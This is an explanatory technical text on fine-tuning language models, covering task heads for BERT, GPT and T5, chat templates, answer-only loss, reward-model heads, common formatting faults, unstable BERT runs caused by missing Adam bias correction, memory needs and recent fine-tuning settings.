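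SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage doesn't answer. Devlin and colleagues handled them without adding new weights, by treating "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at CLS, with a score of S · C + E · C. The system returns a real span only if the best one beats this score by more than a threshold τ, which they chose on development data. But a span head can't return an answer that isn't in the passage word for word, such as a sum of two figures or a plain "yes".

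Tagging gives every word a label. To find names, the model applies the same classifier, softmax(Tᵢ Wᵀ), to each word's hidden state Tᵢ. CoNLL-2003 has four types of name. The usual scheme has two labels for each type, one for the first word of a name and one for the words that continue it, plus one label for everything else. With nine labels, W has 9 × 768 = 6,912 weights. BERT's tokenizer splits some words into several pieces ("Jacksonville" becomes three), so Devlin and colleagues classified only the first piece of each word.

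| Task | Sequences per example | Hidden states used | New weights in the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, three labels | 1 | Last token (GPT) or CLS (BERT) | 2,304 |
| Similarity in GPT | 2, one per order | Sum of the two last tokens | 768 per output |
| Multiple choice | 1 per answer | One per sequence | 768 |
| Answer span | 1 | Every passage token | 1,536 |
| Tagging, nine labels | 1 | First piece of every word | 6,912 |

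The counts leave out biases and GPT's special-token embeddings. A task whose answer is a number, such as a similarity rating, can use a single output. In that case, Hugging Face's BERT uses the squared error as its loss instead of the negative log-probability.

### The cost of left-to-right context

Span and tagging heads depend on what each hidden state contains, and in a left-to-right model the hidden state at "its" contains nothing about the word "rates" that follows. Devlin and colleagues measured the effect by pretraining variants of the smaller BERT on the same text and fine-tuning them in the same way. The scores below are from the development sets, with F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other tasks. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

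| Model | SQuAD | MultiNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 88.5 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 |
| Without next-sentence prediction | 87.9 | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 |
| Left-to-right, without next-sentence prediction | 77.8 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 |
| The same, with a BiLSTM on top | 84.9 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 |

The second and third rows give the fair comparison because neither includes next-sentence prediction. On SQuAD, the model with two-way context scored 87.9, 10.1 points above the left-to-right model's 77.8. The gap was only 0.5 points on sentiment (SST-2) and 1.8 on MultiNLI. Left-to-right context hurts classification less because a classifier can use one hidden state that has access to the whole input.

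The BiLSTM, which started from random weights, tests this explanation because it passes information from right to left after the transformer has finished. It recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points lost on SQuAD, so most of that loss came from context missing at the point where the head made its prediction. The other three points may reflect what two-way pretraining adds inside the layers. Missing context at each token doesn't explain the nine-point drop on MRPC, a whole-sentence task, where the BiLSTM lowered the score further. MRPC's training set may have been too small to train the BiLSTM.

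The obstacle in these 2018 results on small models is specific to heads that pick out tokens in the passage. A decoder can avoid it by writing the answer after the passage, when the whole text is available to it, so the results do not mean that left-to-right models answer reading questions badly.

### Answers as text

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) eliminated separate heads in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. Their model, T5, has an encoder with two-way attention for the input and a decoder that writes the output one token at a time. Every task takes text as input and produces text as output, with a short prefix to identify the task. The entailment pair becomes "mnli premise: The bank raised its rates. hypothesis: Its rates went up." and the target is the word "entailment". A translation task has a prefix such as "translate English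 to German:" and the German sentence as its target.

The output layer is the one that T5 already used in pretraining. It gives every token in the 32,000-entry vocabulary a score, the dot product of the decoder's hidden state h with that token's embedding:

P(token v) = exp(h · e_v) / Σᵤ exp(h · e_u),

where e_v is the embedding of v. GPT had a vocabulary head of the same kind for pretraining, but its classification results came from the new matrix W_y. If "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" were single tokens, T5's three label vectors would be three rows of a table that pretraining had already filled. Fine-tuning adds no weights, and the label vectors start with information about what the words mean. In practice a label may consist of several tokens, and its probability is then the product of theirs.

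Giving up the heads did not noticeably hurt accuracy. T5's baseline gave the exact answer to 80.9% of SQuAD questions, against 80.8% for BERT-base, and scored 84.2 on MultiNLI, against 84.4. The comparison is loose, as Raffel and colleagues acknowledge. The baseline had about 220 million weights, twice as many as BERT-base, but it was pretrained on about 34 billion tokens, against BERT's 137 billion.

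A model that answers in free text can write something that isn't a label at all, such as "hamburger", the example Raffel and colleagues give. They counted any such output as wrong but never observed one from a trained model. To express similarity scores between 1 and 5 as text, they rounded each score to the nearest 0.2 and trained the model to write, for example, "2.6" for 2.57. This turns a numerical task into a choice among 21 strings, and the loss no longer depends directly on how far off a wrong number is.

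T5's output format made roughly half of the WSC training set unusable. Each example in WSC, a test of pronouns, names a candidate noun, and its label states whether the pronoun refers to that noun. T5 instead had to output the correct noun. Examples labeled "false" don't identify it, so Raffel and colleagues dropped them. They also found that changing the wording of the prefixes had limited impact, and they did not pursue the question.

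### Chat templates

Chatbots extend the text-to-text idea to whole conversations. A decoder only continues a sequence of tokens, so the software has to turn a list of messages into one sequence. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes doing this with a chat template, a rule that writes the messages one after another with control tokens around them. Each message has content and a role, usually system (standing instructions), user or assistant.

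For the entailment pair, a typical template would produce a user turn containing an instruction and the two sentences, then an assistant turn containing the word "entailment", with control tokens marking the start and end of each turn. These tokens serve the same purpose as GPT's start, delimiter and end tokens, but the same set is used for every task.

The choice of control tokens is arbitrary, but a fine-tuned model depends on the ones it was trained with. Two chat models fine-tuned from the same Mistral-7B base use different tokens. One brackets each user message as an instruction, and the other labels the speaker of each turn. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists five open models' templates, which range from the plain words "User" and "Assistant" to dedicated header tokens.

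The training data already includes the assistant's turn. When the model is in use, the software adds only the marker that opens this turn, called the generation prompt, and the model writes the rest. Without this marker, some models may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

The network must also learn to produce the control tokens, especially the one that ends a turn. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) used LoRA to train models on many differently worded instructions, and Llama-3.1-8B did not follow the chat template correctly until its output layer was trained too. Qwen3-8B did not need this because its base model already used the template correctly, which shows that some "base" models have learned a chat format before fine-tuning begins. Full fine-tuning avoids the problem because it also updates the output layer.

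### Loss on the answer tokens only

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but usually counts only part of the sequence. If A is the set of positions that hold the answer, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ_{t ∈ A} log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the token at position t. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training tool, explains how this works in code. Every token has a target, and the software replaces the targets that should not count with the number −100, which the loss function skips. Padding gets the same treatment.

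Suppose the entailment prompt takes 30 tokens and the answer takes two, the label and the closing marker. If all 32 tokens counted equally, about 94% of the terms in the loss would come from predicting the instruction and the two sentences. With the mask, only the answer tokens count toward the loss. The prompt still affects training, because the answer's hidden states depend on the prompt's through attention, and the gradient flows back along the same path. Training on the prompt as well would resemble the auxiliary word-prediction loss that GPT used.

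The model predicts each next token from the hidden state at the current one, so it predicts "entailment" from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. GPT's classifier used the same position in 2018. If a developer compares the scores of only three single-token labels, the calculation is again softmax(h W), but W contains three pretrained vectors instead of three randomly initialized ones.

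Answer-only loss isn't the best choice for every purpose. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained chat models on sentences that each stated a relation between two things, in order to add facts rather than teach a way of answering. One version turned every sentence into a user question and an assistant reply and computed the loss on the reply alone, but it didn't produce strong results. The adopted version put each sentence in the user's turn and never used the assistant's turn, so the loss must have fallen on text that answer-only training would ignore.

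### Where added heads remain

Encoders such as ModernBERT, released in December 2024, cannot write out an answer as a decoder does, so developers still normally add a new head to fine-tune them for classification or tagging, much as they did with BERT. An encoder can instead reuse its pretraining head by filling a gap in a template with a label word, but this suits only tasks whose labels are single common words.

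The other common case is the reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers for use in reinforcement learning. Developers usually take a decoder, remove the vocabulary head and add one vector w, so that the score of an answer is r = w · h at its last token. The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The model's probability that the first answer is better is

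exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

which is GPT's multiple-choice head with two candidates. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states are 4,096 numbers long, such a head adds 4,096 weights. Some developers now have a model write its verdict as text instead, but a single number is cheaper to compute and easier to optimise.

### Common faults

Formatting mistakes rarely stop the program, because the model still receives a valid sequence of tokens. Training proceeds, but the score is lower than it should be.

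The best-known fault is a template that differs between training and use. *The Future of Facts* reports that its chat models became much worse at following instructions when they were first trained without a template. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) measured the effect of formatting at use by having two already trained models answer questions from supplied facts. Qwen3-8B answered 65.2% correctly with the chat template and 59.2% with raw text, while Llama-3.1-8B answered 61.5% and 56.0% correctly. Most of the difference came from questions that required combining several facts.

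In other tests, however, the chat template sometimes lowered scores. *CaLLM* (2026) compared Gemma 3's own chat format with the older Alpaca instruction template, without further training. On one benchmark, Gemma's own format lowered the mean score from 0.31 to 0.21, with the largest drops on tasks that require structured output, such as code. On a second benchmark, the two formats scored almost the same, at 0.35 and 0.34. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on mathematics problems, each preceded by one worked example, and found that the chat template lowered accuracy for all six models.

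A model's official template is therefore not always the best way to prompt it. A prompt that opens with a worked example already shows the model what kind of text should follow, and chat markers may interfere. But these three studies changed the format only after training, and none fine-tuned a model in one format and then tested it in another. They therefore provide little evidence about how much such a mismatch hurts performance. Keeping the format the same in training and use remains the safer rule and takes no extra effort.

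Duplicated special tokens are harder to spot. Many tokenizers add a start token automatically, so a template that already contains one produces two. *Knowledge Packs* describes a variant of this error caused by formatting the system and user messages in separate calls. On Llama-3.1, this repeated the start token, added an empty system header and lowered the score by 1.5 percentage points. Formatting the whole conversation in one call and splitting it afterwards avoids the problem.

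Hugging Face warns that the software's end-of-sequence token must match the token that closes a turn in the chat template. If the two differ, the model may finish its answer correctly and then keep writing. With some Qwen base models, the developer has to set the end-of-sequence token by hand.

The loss can also cover the wrong tokens. When the data consists of prompts and completions, Hugging Face's trainer computes the loss only on the completion by default. When the data is stored as whole conversations, the developer has to turn on a separate option to exclude the user's messages. Switching between these formats without adjusting that option therefore changes the training objective.

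Added heads can introduce their own errors. The rows of W are identified only by their order. The ported BERT script orders the MultiNLI labels as contradiction, entailment and neutral, and saves this list to a file. If another program assumes a different order, a well-trained model will seem to confuse its labels systematically. When a decoder's input is padded at the end, the last position may hold a padding token, so the head must use the last real token. Truncation can remove the answer to a SQuAD question. Hugging Face's code then leaves the missing position out of the loss, so the example provides no training signal about where the answer was.

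Developers can spot most of these faults by looking at the input the network receives. The ported BERT script prints the tokens, token IDs, padding mask, segments and label for each of the first five examples. For chat models, *Knowledge Packs* recommends checking that two supposedly equivalent ways of building a prompt produce identical token sequences before drawing conclusions from a difference in scores.

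## Training all the weights

Full fine-tuning takes a few hundred to tens of thousands of gradient descent steps. Each step works as it does in pretraining, but the weights start from useful values and the data is scarce, and both affect the choice of training settings.

### One training step

In the forward pass, BERT turns the 14 tokens of "The bank raised its rates." and "Its rates went up." into hidden states, and the head turns the vector at CLS into three scores. An untrained head gives each label a probability of about one third.

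The backward pass begins at the scores. With a softmax and this loss, the gradient for the score of label k is simply pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the label's probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Here it is about −0.67 for entailment and +0.33 for each of the other labels. If c is the vector that enters the head and wₖ is the weight vector of label k, the chain rule then gives

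∂L/∂wₖ = (pₖ − yₖ) c and ∂L/∂c = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) wₖ.

The gradient for wₖ updates the head, moving the vector for entailment towards c and the other two vectors away from it. The gradient for c continues down into the pretrained network. It is a weighted sum of the head's vectors, which are random at first, so the earliest updates to the pretrained layers have little to do with what the labels mean. Some developers train the head alone for a while before training the other weights too.

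Only the output at CLS affects the loss, but the last layer's attention uses the keys and values of all 14 tokens to compute that output. The gradient therefore spreads to every token in that layer and continues through the eleven layers below. Each attention and feed-forward step adds its output to its input, so the gradient also passes directly down through these additions. Every weight matrix receives its own gradient in the process.

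The gradient reaches the token, position and segment vectors at the bottom of the network. The token "rates" occurs twice, so its row of the embedding table receives the sum of two gradients. The pair contains 11 different tokens, and the task loss gives no gradient to the other rows of the 30,000-row table. A batch of 32 sequences of 128 tokens has 4,096 positions, so it reaches less than 14% of the rows. A word that never occurs in the fine-tuning data keeps practically the same input embedding, while the layers that process it change.

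A language-modelling loss can change the whole table. GPT uses tied embeddings, which means that the table that supplies the input vectors also scores the possible next tokens. If h is the hidden state that makes the prediction, the row e_v for token v receives the gradient

∂L/∂e_v = (P(v) − 1) h if v is the correct next token, and P(v) h otherwise.

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every row receives some gradient at every position. Most of these gradients are tiny, but Adam rescales them, so they can still move a row noticeably. Many recent models use separate input and output tables. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion weights, lists untied embeddings for all six. In such a model, next-token training sends gradient to every output row but only to the input rows of tokens in the batch.

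Before the update, the software often clips the gradient, which means scaling the whole gradient down to a length of 1 if its total length over all weights is greater than that. This limits the influence of an unusual batch. The optimizer then changes the weights, and the next batch begins.

### The settings of 2018

| Setting | GPT, pretraining | GPT, fine-tuning | BERT, pretraining | BERT, fine-tuning on GLUE |
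|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sequences per batch | 64 | 32 | 256 | 32 |
| Epochs | 100 | 3 | about 40 | 3 |
| Warm-up | 2,000 steps | 0.2% of steps | 10,000 steps | 10% of steps |
| Decay after warm-up | Cosine | Linear | Linear | Linear |

The fine-tuning values given for GPT are the ones used for most tasks. Radford and colleagues, who trained the model, report a learning rate of 6.25 × 10⁻⁵, but Devlin and colleagues give it as 5 × 10⁻⁵.

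Neither team explains the settings at length, but the reasons are fairly clear. The learning rate is lower than in pretraining because the weights already work well, and large steps could destroy what they encode before the head has learned anything useful. Three epochs are usually enough because the network has little to learn from scratch, and repeating a small dataset many times can cause overfitting. A small batch makes the gradient noisier but allows more updates per epoch. Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually from zero while the head is still random and Adam's running averages are based on only a few batches. The later decay lets the weights settle. Both models also use dropout, which sets a random 10% of certain values in the network to zero at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

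The same settings produce runs of very different lengths on different datasets. Three epochs in batches of 32 take about 36,750 steps on MultiNLI but only 233 on RTE. GPT's warm-up, set at 0.2% of training, lasts 73 steps on MultiNLI and less than one step on RTE. Devlin and colleagues found that datasets with more than 100,000 examples were far less sensitive to the settings than small ones. They recommended trying every combination of two batch sizes, three learning rates and two, three or four epochs, which is practical when a run takes minutes.

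### GPT's auxiliary loss

Radford and colleagues kept some next-token prediction during fine-tuning. They maximised

L₃ = L₂ + λL₁, with λ = 0.5,

where L₂ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct labels and L₁ is the pretraining objective, computed on the text of the labelled examples. The network thus learns to classify a sentence pair and to predict its words at the same time. They say that this helped the model generalise and sped up training, but their own comparison gives only partial support.

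| Task | Training examples | With auxiliary loss | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 392,000 | 81.8 | 81.1 | +0.7 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 363,000 | 70.3 | 69.8 | +0.5 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 88.1 | 86.9 | +1.2 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 91.3 | 92.0 | −0.7 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,500 | 45.4 | 47.9 | −2.5 |
| STS-B | 5,700 | 82.0 | 83.2 | −1.2 |
| MRPC | 3,500 | 82.3 | 84.9 | −2.6 |
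| RTE | 2,500 | 56.0 | 54.4 | +1.6 |
| Average | | 74.7 | 75.0 | −0.3 |

Radford and colleagues conclude that only larger datasets benefit. The three largest did gain and four of the five smaller ones lost, but RTE, the smallest, gained the most. Task type fits the results at least as well, since all three inference tasks gained. Eight tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right, and differences of one or two points on small datasets may be due to chance, as later experiments with repeated runs showed for BERT.

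BERT's fine-tuning had no such extra loss. Decoders get a similar effect when the loss also counts the prompt's tokens, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fine-tuned models on question-answering tasks with and without prompt tokens in the loss. Including them usually involves no λ, so the length of the question determines how much word prediction matters.

### Runs that fail

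Devlin and colleagues reported that fine-tuning the larger BERT, which has 340 million weights, was sometimes unstable on small datasets. The smaller BERT did not have this problem. They fine-tuned the larger model several times, each time with a new randomly initialized head and a new order of examples, and kept the version that did best on the development set.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured how much these two random choices matter in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times with identical settings, combining 25 random heads with 25 data orders on each of RTE, MRPC and CoLA, and 15 with 15 on SST-2. The head had only 2,048 weights, or 0.0006% of the model. On RTE, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 points across all runs, 6.6 among runs with the same head and 6.7 among runs with the same data order, so fixing either choice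 hardly reduced the variation. On SST-2, which has 67,000 examples, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

The best of the 625 runs on RTE reached 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier reports for the same model. But Dodge and colleagues chose that run using the same 277 validation examples they scored it on, so the figure is too optimistic. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested selected models on separate data. They found that the expected test score began to fall with too many restarts, and they recommend five or ten.

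Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, count a run as failed if its final accuracy is no better than always choosing the most common label, which gives 53% on RTE. The training loss in a failed run stays near 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of one half, so the model hasn't learned even its training examples. In the failed RTE run they examined, the gradients were large near the head but almost vanished in the lower layers. In a successful run, the gradients were also small for the first 70 steps, then grew to nearly a hundred times the size of those in the failed run.

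Dodge and colleagues found that developers can often spot these failures early and save computing time by stopping the runs. On CoLA, they could do so halfway through the first epoch. On MRPC, with enough computing time for 20 full runs, the best strategy was to start 41 runs, train each to 30%, and finish only the 11 most promising.

Mosbach and colleagues found that most failed runs on small datasets were caused by too few updates, although many researchers had blamed the size of the datasets or forgetting of the pretraining task. They cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 training examples each. Training for three epochs on the reduced data produced many more failed runs. When they instead trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, only one of 75 runs failed (25 per task). The models were less accurate than with all the data, but training was about as stable.

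The failed models did forget, becoming much worse at predicting hidden words. Restoring about ten of the 24 layers, from the top down, to their pretrained weights largely repaired this. But these models had not learned the new task either, so the new task can't simply have displaced the old one. Mosbach and colleagues argue that the forgetting resulted from failed optimisation, in which large gradients kept changing the top layers while the lower layers barely changed.

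### Steps that are too large at the start

A missing correction in BERT's version of Adam explains many of the failures. At every step t, Adam updates its two running averages, m for the gradient g and v for its square:

mₜ = 0.9mₜ₋₁ + 0.1gₜ and vₜ = 0.999vₜ₋₁ + 0.001gₜ².

Both start at zero when fine-tuning begins, so they are too small at first. The standard algorithm corrects for this by dividing mₜ by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and vₜ by 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Devlin and colleagues left the correction out, and several widely used software libraries copied their version. Because the weights move in proportion to m/√v, and v takes much longer than m to build up, each uncorrected step is too large by the factor

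(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ).

This factor is 3.2 at the first step, peaks at about 6.6 around step 12, and is still 2.2 at step 233, the end of a three-epoch run on RTE. On MultiNLI it falls close to 1 within the first tenth of training, which helps explain why fine-tuning on large datasets was stable.

Warm-up doesn't solve the problem in a short run. With 10% warm-up, a 233-step run reaches its peak learning rate at step 23, when uncorrected steps are still six times too large. A nominal rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is then effectively 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, slightly above the peak rate of BERT's pretraining.

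Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT with 50 seeds on each of four small datasets, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%. The correction greatly reduced the spread of scores on the four datasets but made no difference on the full MultiNLI. Hugging Face's library had already switched to the corrected version in July 2019, so the fault mainly affects how to interpret older results.

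### Longer training and other remedies

Mosbach and colleagues used the correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of three, keeping the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the warm-up at 10%. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 25 seeds on the development sets, with the best run in brackets.

| Task | BERT's original recipe | Correction and 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 50.9 ± 4.5 (67.5) | 67.3 ± 2.7 (71.1) |
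| MRPC (F1) | 84.0 ± 3.9 (91.2) | 90.3 ± 0.8 (91.7) |
| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 45.6 ± 25.6 (64.6) | 62.1 ± 1.8 (65.3) |

The means rose much more than the best scores, so the new recipe mostly prevents failures and does little to improve a run that would have succeeded anyway. Some variation remains even among runs that fit the training data almost perfectly. RTE's development set has 278 examples, so a standard deviation of 2.7 points is seven or eight answers.

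Longer training helps partly because it lengthens the warm-up. With batches of 16, 20 epochs on RTE take about 3,100 steps, and the first 310 are warm-up. At step 12, when uncorrected steps would be most oversized, the learning rate is only 4% of its peak, so extra epochs can largely make up for a missing correction, as both teams observed.

The benefit of extra steps varies by task. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of steps separately for each dataset, using the corrected Adam. On a 1,000-example sample of MultiNLI, longer training raised the mean test accuracy from 52.2 to 67.5, because three epochs had allowed only 96 steps. On the full RTE it rose from 69.5 to 72.3, while MRPC and CoLA did not improve. They also reset the pooler and up to six of the top layers to random weights before fine-tuning. With three epochs, this raised accuracy on the small MultiNLI sample to 66.4, but longer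 training removed most of the advantage. The gain at three epochs suggests that BERT's top layers are too specialised in the pretraining task to be a good starting point.

Another remedy is to give the lower layers smaller learning rates, as Howard and Ruder did in ULMFiT. If the top layer has rate η, the layer k places below it has rate ηdᵏ, for some d below 1. With d = 0.9, the lowest of 24 layers learns at about 9% of the top layer's rate. Lower layers are thought to need less change because they encode more general information about language. With the corrected Adam, however, average scores rose only from 90.8 to 91.3 on MRPC and from 89.0 to 89.2 on STS-B, both within the spread between seeds. Zhang and colleagues found no noticeable benefit from methods that pull the weights towards zero or towards their pretrained values. They suggest that such techniques had previously helped by compensating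 for the faulty optimizer.

Where a larger related task existed, training on it first helped much more than any adjustment of the optimizer. The larger BERT averaged 81.8 on RTE when it was first fine-tuned on MultiNLI, compared with 69.5 without that step. Unlike the optimizer adjustments, this method requires extra labelled data, in this case 392,000 examples.

Later work adopted the fixes that needed less compute. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) used the corrected Adam, 10% warm-up, five epochs and 20 seeds as its standard setup for BERT and RoBERTa. Recent work suggests that outright failure is less common in decoders. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) ran full fine-tuning with 288 combinations of model, dataset, batch size and learning rate, and every run ended with a lower validation loss than the untuned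 model. These decoders reuse a pretrained output layer instead of starting with a random head, which may help. But the team kept the seeds fixed, so the result is only weak evidence of how much scores vary by chance.

### Memory

Full fine-tuning needs much more memory than running the finished model. In the usual mixed-precision setup, the network computes in a 16-bit format while the optimizer keeps 32-bit numbers. *Ψ-0.6* (2026), a report on a model for text and images with about eight billion weights, describes this setup, with bfloat16 for computation and 32-bit master weights and optimizer state. If the gradients are also in 16 bits, a model with seven billion weights needs the following amounts of memory.

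| Stored numbers | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for computation | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
| Master copy of the weights | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Running the model needs only the 14 GB of 16-bit weights, plus working space. Training also needs the master copy because a fine-tuning update is often so small that rounding would erase it if the software added it directly to a 16-bit weight. By the same count, training the larger BERT needs about 5.4 GB, which fits easily on the 16 GB processors that Dodge and colleagues used. Training a model with seven billion weights needs more memory than a single 80 GB processor has.

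The total excludes activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Their memory use grows with the batch size and the length of the text. Activation checkpointing stores only some activations and recomputes the rest, which saves memory but adds roughly one extra forward pass. Gradient accumulation processes a large batch in small pieces and adds up their gradients before one update. Developers also divide the weights, gradients and optimizer state among several processors. With eight processors, each holds 14 GB of the 112 GB.

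*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) combined all three techniques to fine-tune models of up to eight billion weights on eight 80 GB processors. Each processor handled two examples at a time and accumulated gradients over 16 rounds, giving a batch of 2 × 16 × 8 = 256. LoRA avoids most of the memory use because the frozen weights need no gradients, master copy or optimizer state. For a seven-billion-weight model, LoRA with 5% as many trainable weights needs about 20 GB before activations. It saves less time than memory. O'Neill and colleagues measured almost the same time per step for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

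### Settings in 2025 and 2026

Learning rates for SFT have changed little since 2018, although models are now far larger. The table lists full fine-tuning settings from four recent works, including *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026), which studies how to arrange training data.

| Source | Model | Peak learning rate | Batch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 million tokens | 2 |
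| Ettinger and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B, chat version | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 million tokens | 2 |
| Ettinger and colleagues | Olmo 3 32B, reasoning version | 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 million tokens | 2 |
| *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* | Qwen3-1.7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 sequences | 3 |
| *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Three models of up to 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 256 examples | 10 |
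| *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* | Small models trained for the study | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 examples | 6 |

For the 32-billion-weight Olmo model, the team averaged the weights from two runs with different learning rates.

The amount of data has changed far more. A batch of a million tokens is about 250 times as large as 32 sequences of 128 tokens. *K2-Horizon* reports SFT on 330 billion tokens for its largest model, more than twice what BERT processed in pretraining. Fine-tuning at that scale has little in common with three passes over a few thousand sentence pairs, even if the learning rate is similar.

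O'Neill and colleagues tested whether the best learning rate depends on model size. They fine-tuned nine decoders, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. The best rate for full fine-tuning was near 3 × 10⁻⁵ throughout, with at most a slight decline in larger models. Using that value everywhere, instead of the best rate tested for each model and task, raised the validation loss by only 0.005 on average. Longer examples favoured rates up to about twice as high. All the runs lasted a single epoch and used data that the team had filtered for quality, so this rate is only a good first guess for other settings.

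Recommendations for the number of epochs seem to conflict. Mosbach and colleagues recommend 20 for small datasets, while O'Neill and colleagues recommend about two. In the 2026 experiments, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose. After eight epochs, it was 40 to 120% higher on the harder tasks. Task scores still held steady or improved, much as BERT's accuracy on RTE did not fall when its training loss approached zero. Loss can rise without the model making more mistakes, because overconfidence increases the loss on the mistakes it does make.

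The reason to stop early is that further training can weaken the model's other abilities. When fine-tuned on one task, Qwen3-8B correctly followed 73% of general formatting instructions after two epochs but only 34% after eight. That loss matters for a chatbot but not for a classifier that only labels sentence pairs.

Warming up the learning rate and then decaying it also remains standard. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) used two epochs, with warm-up over the first 3% of steps and a linear decay to zero. O'Neill and colleagues compared a constant rate with a decaying one in a single eight-epoch setting. Validation loss was almost the same (0.13 and 0.14), but the model trained at a constant rate followed 15% of the general instructions correctly, against 39% with decay. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that keeping the rate high to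 the end can do damage that doesn't show up in the task's loss.

AdamW is still the usual optimizer, but Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of rescaling every weight separately, is a serious alternative. When O'Neill and colleagues used Muon for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, its best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's. Validation loss was at most 0.012 lower than with AdamW and task scores were about the same, but the model followed general instructions nine percentage points more often on average. The choice of optimizer can therefore affect how well a model retains its earlier abilities, even when it hardly affects performance on the fine-tuning task.

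## Measuring how much the weights changed

After training, the developer first confirms that the new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, was trained from the original one. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives ΔW, the change in each matrix W, and dividing the size of ΔW by the size of the original W gives the relative change. The developer can then compare layers and examine the singular values of each ΔW, which show whether the change consists of a few strong patterns or many weak ones. It helps to estimate the size of the change by hand beforehand, because rounding and badly chosen measures have led researchers to wrong conclusions about fine-tuning.

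### Estimating the distance by hand

Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, and BERT's three epochs on MultiNLI take 36,750 steps. With a peak learning rate of 0.00002 and a linear decay to zero, the average rate is half the peak. A weight that moved in the same direction at every step would travel

½ × 0.00002 × 36,750 ≈ 0.37.

If the direction were random at each step, most steps would cancel out. The typical distance would then grow only with the square root of the number of steps:

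0.00002 × √(36,750 / 3) ≈ 0.002,

where the division by 3 accounts for the decay. The random weights of a new BERT head have a standard deviation of 0.02. A change of 0.37 would swamp a weight of that size, while a change of 0.002 would alter it by a tenth.

The larger figure is not a strict limit. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calculates that a single Adam step can reach ten times the learning rate in the worst case, although steps in stable training are typically close to the learning rate.

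Measurements are much closer to the smaller figure. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (Radiya-Dixit and Wang, 2020) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on eight GLUE tasks. Across the tasks, the distance from the pretrained weights grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as it would if the signs of the updates were random. The angle between the old and new weights was about 0.2 degrees after RTE, the shortest run, and 5 degrees after MultiNLI, the longest. For comparison, two independent random initialisations are 90 degrees apart.

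Newer experiments allow a more direct check. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained all the attention and feed-forward matrices of two small decoders, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, while keeping the embeddings frozen. The table compares the two hand estimates with the typical change per weight in Qwen, calculated from the total length of each update. The learning rate followed a cosine curve, so 3/8 replaces the factor of 1/3.

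| Training data | Steps | Peak learning rate | If all steps agreed | If signs were random | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (SFT) | 1,840 | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.00053 | 0.00055 |
| Wikipedia | 1,910 | 0.00002 | 0.019 | 0.00054 | 0.00064 |
| Python code | 680 | 0.00002 | 0.007 | 0.00032 | 0.00033 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 570 | 0.000005 | 0.0014 | 0.000073 | 0.000072 |

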